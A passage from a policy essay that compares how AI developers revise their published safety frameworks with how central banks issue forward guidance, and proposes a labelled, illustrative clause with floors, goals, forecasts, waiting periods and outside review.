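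Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their trigger is more specific than the petition's, but they say less than Amodei about how to check it. Their proposal could restrain developers in an assurance game, where they mainly need to know what the others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would be tempted to exceed the limit after accepting it.

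The same day, Amodei published his own next steps, proposing legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. A law could supply the penalty that the voluntary proposals lack. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying out a delay short enough for a company to accept alone. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it waits 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable.

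Even a law binding every American developer would not bind their Chinese rivals. Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies could slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China's, because a longer slowdown would let unrestrained projects pull ahead. He also thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. If the lead were eight months, democracies could not gain that much time on their own. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down.

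## How can a plan be written so that it can be revised and still be believed?

Until governments agree on joint rules, each developer will keep writing its own plan and will sometimes need to change it. Central banks also have to change course without losing people's trust, and much of their experience concerns how clearly they separate binding statements from non-binding ones.

### Fixed goals and free means

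The economist Milton Friedman wanted central banks to expand the money supply by the same percentage every year, whatever happened to the economy. No country has adopted a rule that strict. Many have instead chosen inflation targeting, in which the central bank announces the inflation rate it wants and adjusts interest rates as it sees fit to reach it. Bernanke and Mishkin (1997), in *Inflation Targeting*, called this "constrained discretion" because the goal is fixed but the bank chooses the means.

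Bernanke (2003), in *"Constrained Discretion" and Monetary Policy*, argued that a good record gives a central bank more freedom. In 2001 the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by 4.75 percentage points in just under a year to fight a recession, and people's expectations of inflation hardly moved. In the late 1960s, by contrast, the Fed used up two decades of trust in stable prices within a few years.

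A developer could copy inflation targeting by promising to keep the risk from its models below a certain level while staying free to choose its safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy moved partly in that direction. Official statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can see whether a central bank has met its target, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that way. A fixed goal therefore doesn't constrain a developer much by itself, so a safety plan also needs some fixed means, such as minimum safeguards, that outsiders might be able to check.

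### Forecasts and promises

In January 2012 the Fed announced that it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until at least late 2014. It might have been forecasting a weak economy, in which it would have kept rates low anyway. Or it might have been promising to keep them low even after the economy recovered, so that people would expect a boom and start spending sooner.

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) named these two kinds of statement in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*. A Delphic statement, named after the Greek oracle, forecasts what the bank will probably do. An Odyssean statement commits the bank to doing it, much as Odysseus bound himself by having his crew tie him to the mast. An Odyssean promise is time-inconsistent because, once the recovery arrives, the bank has already benefited from being believed and would rather raise rates. Only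 the bank's reputation holds it to the promise.

One of the four economists regularly attended the Fed's meetings, so the others could have asked him which meaning was right. They used only public information because they wanted to know what an outsider could tell. They found that outsiders treated the Fed's statements partly as forecasts. When a statement unexpectedly pointed to higher interest rates, professional forecasters lowered their forecasts of unemployment, although higher rates normally increase it. The forecasters had apparently concluded that the Fed had favorable information about the economy.

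Readers can likewise take a safety plan as an assessment of danger or as a promise. If a developer deletes a threshold, readers may conclude that the danger has shrunk, when the developer has only decided to promise less.

### The Bank of England's guidance of August 2013

In the summer of 2013, the British economy was beginning to recover and the Bank of England's interest rate was 0.5%. In *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee announced that it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment had fallen from around 8% to 7%. The guidance would lapse if any of three "knockouts" occurred.

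- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months, against a target of 2%.
- People's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
- A separate committee responsible for financial stability judged that low rates seriously threatened it and that regulators could not contain the threat by other means.

The Bank called 7% unemployment a "threshold" and not a "trigger", because reaching it would make the committee reconsider interest rates without obliging it to act. The conditions on inflation, inflation expectations and financial stability constrain the Bank to different degrees. The inflation condition has a number but depends on the committee's own forecast, and the expectations condition has no number. Only the financial stability condition gives the decision to a different committee.

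The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) record an eight-to-one vote to adopt the framework. Martin Weale voted against it because he wanted the inflation condition to use a shorter time horizon, though he intended to apply the framework as adopted. A developer could publish its board's votes on revisions in the same way.

The Bank of England's forward guidance was closer to a forecast than a promise. Bean (2013), in *Global aspects of unconventional monetary policies*, explained that the Bank mainly wanted to clarify how it would react to events. He thought a committee whose members vote individually and change regularly couldn't credibly bind its future members. A company's board can't credibly bind its future members either.

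Traders seem to have understood. Weale (2013), in *Forward guidance and its effects*, compared market prices just before and just after the announcement. Expected interest rates up to three years ahead moved by no more than 0.02 percentage points, but uncertainty about rates fell by about 30% at three months ahead and 23% at six months. The guidance may already have lowered expected rates before the announcement, since traders had seen it coming. In an informal survey, they estimated that expected rates were about a quarter of a point lower than they would have been without it. *Forward guidance at the zero lower bound*, a 2014 article, reports a similar pattern at four major central banks, where guidance made short-term expectations less volatile but had less clear effects on their level.

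Newspapers and broadcasters mostly read the Bank of England's forward guidance as a promise. The full rule ran to 360 words, so its conditions were easy to miss. *What is the right amount of guidance?* (Miles, 2014) includes examples of this reading, such as a BBC explanation that forward guidance meant "making a promise about the future". Other people saw that the Bank had not made a commitment and complained that it was being evasive.

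Unemployment then fell much faster than the Bank expected. In November 2013 the Bank saw only about a two-thirds chance that unemployment would reach 7% within three years, but it did so by early 2014. The committee left interest rates unchanged and switched to vaguer guidance that increases would be gradual. Critics thought it had abandoned its plan. Miles replied that the old guidance covered only the period before unemployment reached 7%, so the Bank had to update it. He is right about what the guidance said, but someone who had taken out a loan after reading "promise" in a headline might not have been reassured.

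### Sorting a safety plan

A safety plan contains at least three kinds of statement, and readers need to know which is which. Floors are minimum requirements that bind the company. Goals are targets that it pursues and reports on. Forecasts describe what it expects to happen.

| Kind | Example | What it means if the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Anthropic's promise to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known weapons | It has broken a promise |
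| Goal | A target date in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | It should report the miss and explain it |
| Forecast | OpenAI's expectation in 2025 that it would update its framework before any model reached Critical | It was wrong, and should correct the forecast as soon as it knows |

Floors need the most protection from revision, and a company can set them even when it is very unsure which safeguards will prove right. It should be able to change its goals and forecasts easily, because an out-of-date forecast misleads people.

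Readers and a company can disagree about what kind of commitment the company has made. Most readers took Anthropic's old pause commitment for a floor, but in practice the company treated it more like a goal, which it pursued while it seemed achievable and then replaced.

OpenAI's clause on competitors caused a different confusion. It permits the company to lower its safeguards but doesn't predict that it will. Goldman and Kahn's article in Fortune (2025) mentioned only one of the clause's conditions, a similar release by a rival, and so made the permission sound almost like a forecast, much as the British headlines did. OpenAI could have reduced the risk of this misreading by saying how likely it thought it was to use the clause.

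People can also mistake a company's minimum commitments for a complete list of what it will do. After readers commented on its February 2026 policy, Anthropic had to clarify that it could still pause.

Some sentences fit more than one kind. OpenAI writes in its 2025 framework, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the risks have been sufficiently reduced. That could be a promise or a description of current practice. In the same passage OpenAI mentions "meeting our commitments", which suggests a promise, but in 2026 it described the framework as reflecting its "evolving practices". A label in the sentence would show which it is. Anthropic used such a label in October 2024, when it introduced its plans for ASL-3 safeguards as "non-binding descriptions".

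### Rules for changing the rules

A company can clearly label a commitment as a minimum and still lower it later. Several measures would make such a revision easier to trust, but most developers use few of them.

**Requiring notice before a looser rule takes effect** removes much of the reason for loosening. If a safeguard takes three months to build and a looser rule takes effect only after three months' notice, dropping the safeguard can't bring the launch forward. A company could get round this by announcing a loosening long before it needs one, so an unused notice should expire. No leading developer appears to promise a waiting period. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic's 2025 policy promised to publish changes before they took effect, which is slightly stricter than its current rule of publishing them the same day.

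**A published comparison with the old text** makes it harder to delete a promise quietly. By May 2026, Anthropic's policy page included marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which removed the pause commitment. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, so a company can still hide a dropped promise by rewriting everything at once. It would do better to list every old promise and mark each as kept, moved, weakened or dropped.

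**Reasons that outsiders can check** help them judge whether a company revised its plan because it learned something or because it was tempted to break it. A company could go further than the justification the new American laws require by specifying in advance what evidence would support a looser rule. Magic, a small developer of coding models, comes closest to doing this. Its policy allows it to raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. A company can evade such a requirement by citing confidential tests or publishing only the evidence that suits it.

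**A harder procedure for loosening a plan than for tightening it** offsets the company's bias towards too few safeguards. Magic needs its board's approval, with advice from outside security and AI safety experts, to raise its threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI each use the same procedure for loosening and tightening. The easiest way round a harder procedure is to combine loosening and tightening in one revision. Anthropic's 2024 revision combined them by dropping a fixed safety margin and adding a general duty that was stricter in principle. The harder procedure should therefore apply whenever any part of a revision permits something that the old text forbade.

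**Revising a plan before a threshold is near** avoids changes made when the company is most tempted to loosen it. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it. But the company knows before anyone else how close its models are, and can claim that a threshold is still far off. Fixed review dates help because they don't depend on a particular model. Google DeepMind promises to update its framework at least once a year. OpenAI promised only to review its own that often, and outsiders can't tell whether a review that changed nothing took place. OpenAI announced its rewrite just as Astra neared the Critical level, which is a problem only if the new version is looser.

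**Approval by someone who doesn't gain from the revision** counters a developer's bias toward changes that benefit it. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises a yearly outside review of its framework, but the reviewer can only advise. No developer appears to let an outsider refuse a revision. A developer that did could still choose a friendly reviewer, withhold information or replace a reviewer who objected too often. Giving the reviewer a fixed term and guaranteed access to information would make this harder.

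### A sample clause

The clause below combines these devices. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

1. *Floor.* If any model completes at least half of the tasks on a published list of computer intrusions without human help, the company will stop training it and keep it in an isolated environment until an outside reviewer confirms that three listed controls work.
2. *Goal.* The company aims to have the controls ready by 30 June and will report its progress every quarter.
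3. *Forecast.* The company expects a model to reach this level within two years.
4. *Revision.* The company may tighten point 1 at any time. To permit anything that point 1 forbids, it must publish the old and new wording side by side with its evidence, wait 90 days and get the agreement of the reviewer, whom it can't dismiss during a fixed term.
5. *Changes to the procedure.* The company may loosen point 4 only by following point 4.

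Suppose a model completes 60% of the tasks, so the company stops training it. Staff then discover that solutions to many of the tasks were in the model's training data. On new tasks of the same difficulty, it completes only 10%. The company publishes this evidence and proposes a new list. The reviewer writes another set of tasks, gets a similar result and agrees. After 90 days the new list takes effect and training resumes.

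Suppose the model completes 60% of the listed tasks and 55% of the reviewer's new ones, and a rival has just released a similar model. The company argues that the list is out of date, but the reviewer refuses the revision because the new tasks show that the ability is real. The clause can't stop the company from going ahead, but the company would then be openly breaking a promise and couldn't call that a revision. It also can't avoid the rule by calling the model a coding tool, as xAI did, because point 1 covers any model.

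Even without a reviewer, the waiting period would separate these cases to some extent. In the earlier example, any penalty between 4 and 11 stopped a developer that was merely tempted but not one that had learned something. A wait that reduces the developer's payoff by 4.5 falls in that range, and it works whether or not newspapers notice or readers get angry. But if higher stakes raise the gain from skipping from 4 to 24, a loss of 4.5 won't deter the developer, and the rule depends on the reviewer.

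Results near the threshold are harder to judge. If the model completed 45% of the new tasks, the company could argue that it was below the threshold, and the reviewer could reply that the difference might be due to chance. The decision still requires judgment, but the clause moves some of it to the reviewer, who has less to gain.

### Can the procedure do as much harm as a bad rule?

In the leaked-solutions case, the company lost 90 days to a faulty test even though everyone involved behaved sensibly. A reviewer could also be slow, badly informed or too cautious. Because point 5 protects the procedure itself, a mistake in the procedure would be the hardest to correct.

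Miles's work gives some idea of how the risk of binding grows with time. He simulated a central bank that fixed its interest rates in advance on its best forecast. Four years ahead, the rate had about a 10% chance of being at least 2.5 percentage points too low and a 10% chance of being at least 2 points too high. Circumstances have much less time to change during a 90-day wait, though AI changes faster than the British economy.

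The company can limit the harm from the procedure without giving it up. It could let the reviewer shorten the wait when the evidence is clear, and make a refusal expire after, say, 180 days if the company publishes the reviewer's objections before going ahead. A bad procedure could then delay a revision by about six months at most. This also limits the protection, because a developer willing to wait six months could escape any floor. Still, six months is several times as long as OpenAI's whole summer slowdown, and it would give staff, regulators and rivals time to respond.

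Advance notice can be dangerous if the floor concerns security, because announcing that a company will soon stop guarding against some kind of theft helps thieves. In such cases the company could give the details to the reviewer and a regulator and publish only a summary.

### Would it be better to publish less?

A company that publishes only general aims never has to explain a broken promise. Miles came to prefer simple qualitative guidance, such as a statement that interest rates would probably rise gradually to a level below the old normal. He worried that the more precise a bank's guidance is, the more people will take it for a rule the bank will always follow. But he didn't think a bank should stay silent just to avoid changing its guidance.

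Evidence from the Fed is mixed. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) found that a purely rule-based policy would have done better than the Fed's guidance in the first years after the crisis. But the Odyssean part of the guidance, which committed the Fed to future policy, appears to have helped the economy from late 2011, after the Fed started to name dates.

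Vague guidance is also safer for a central bank than for an AI developer. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the public can see every month whether the Bank has met it. If a developer published only vague aims, outsiders would have nothing comparable to check, and the company would lose the internal pressure that Karnofsky valued in the old policy. The law also already requires the largest developers to publish a framework.

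A developer can sensibly reduce the number of floors it sets. Outsiders would learn more from three floors that it keeps than from thirty that it might revise, and it could publish as many goals and forecasts as it liked beside them. But a short list will look weak next to a rival's longer one, so companies will be tempted to pad theirs unless readers learn to count only the floors.
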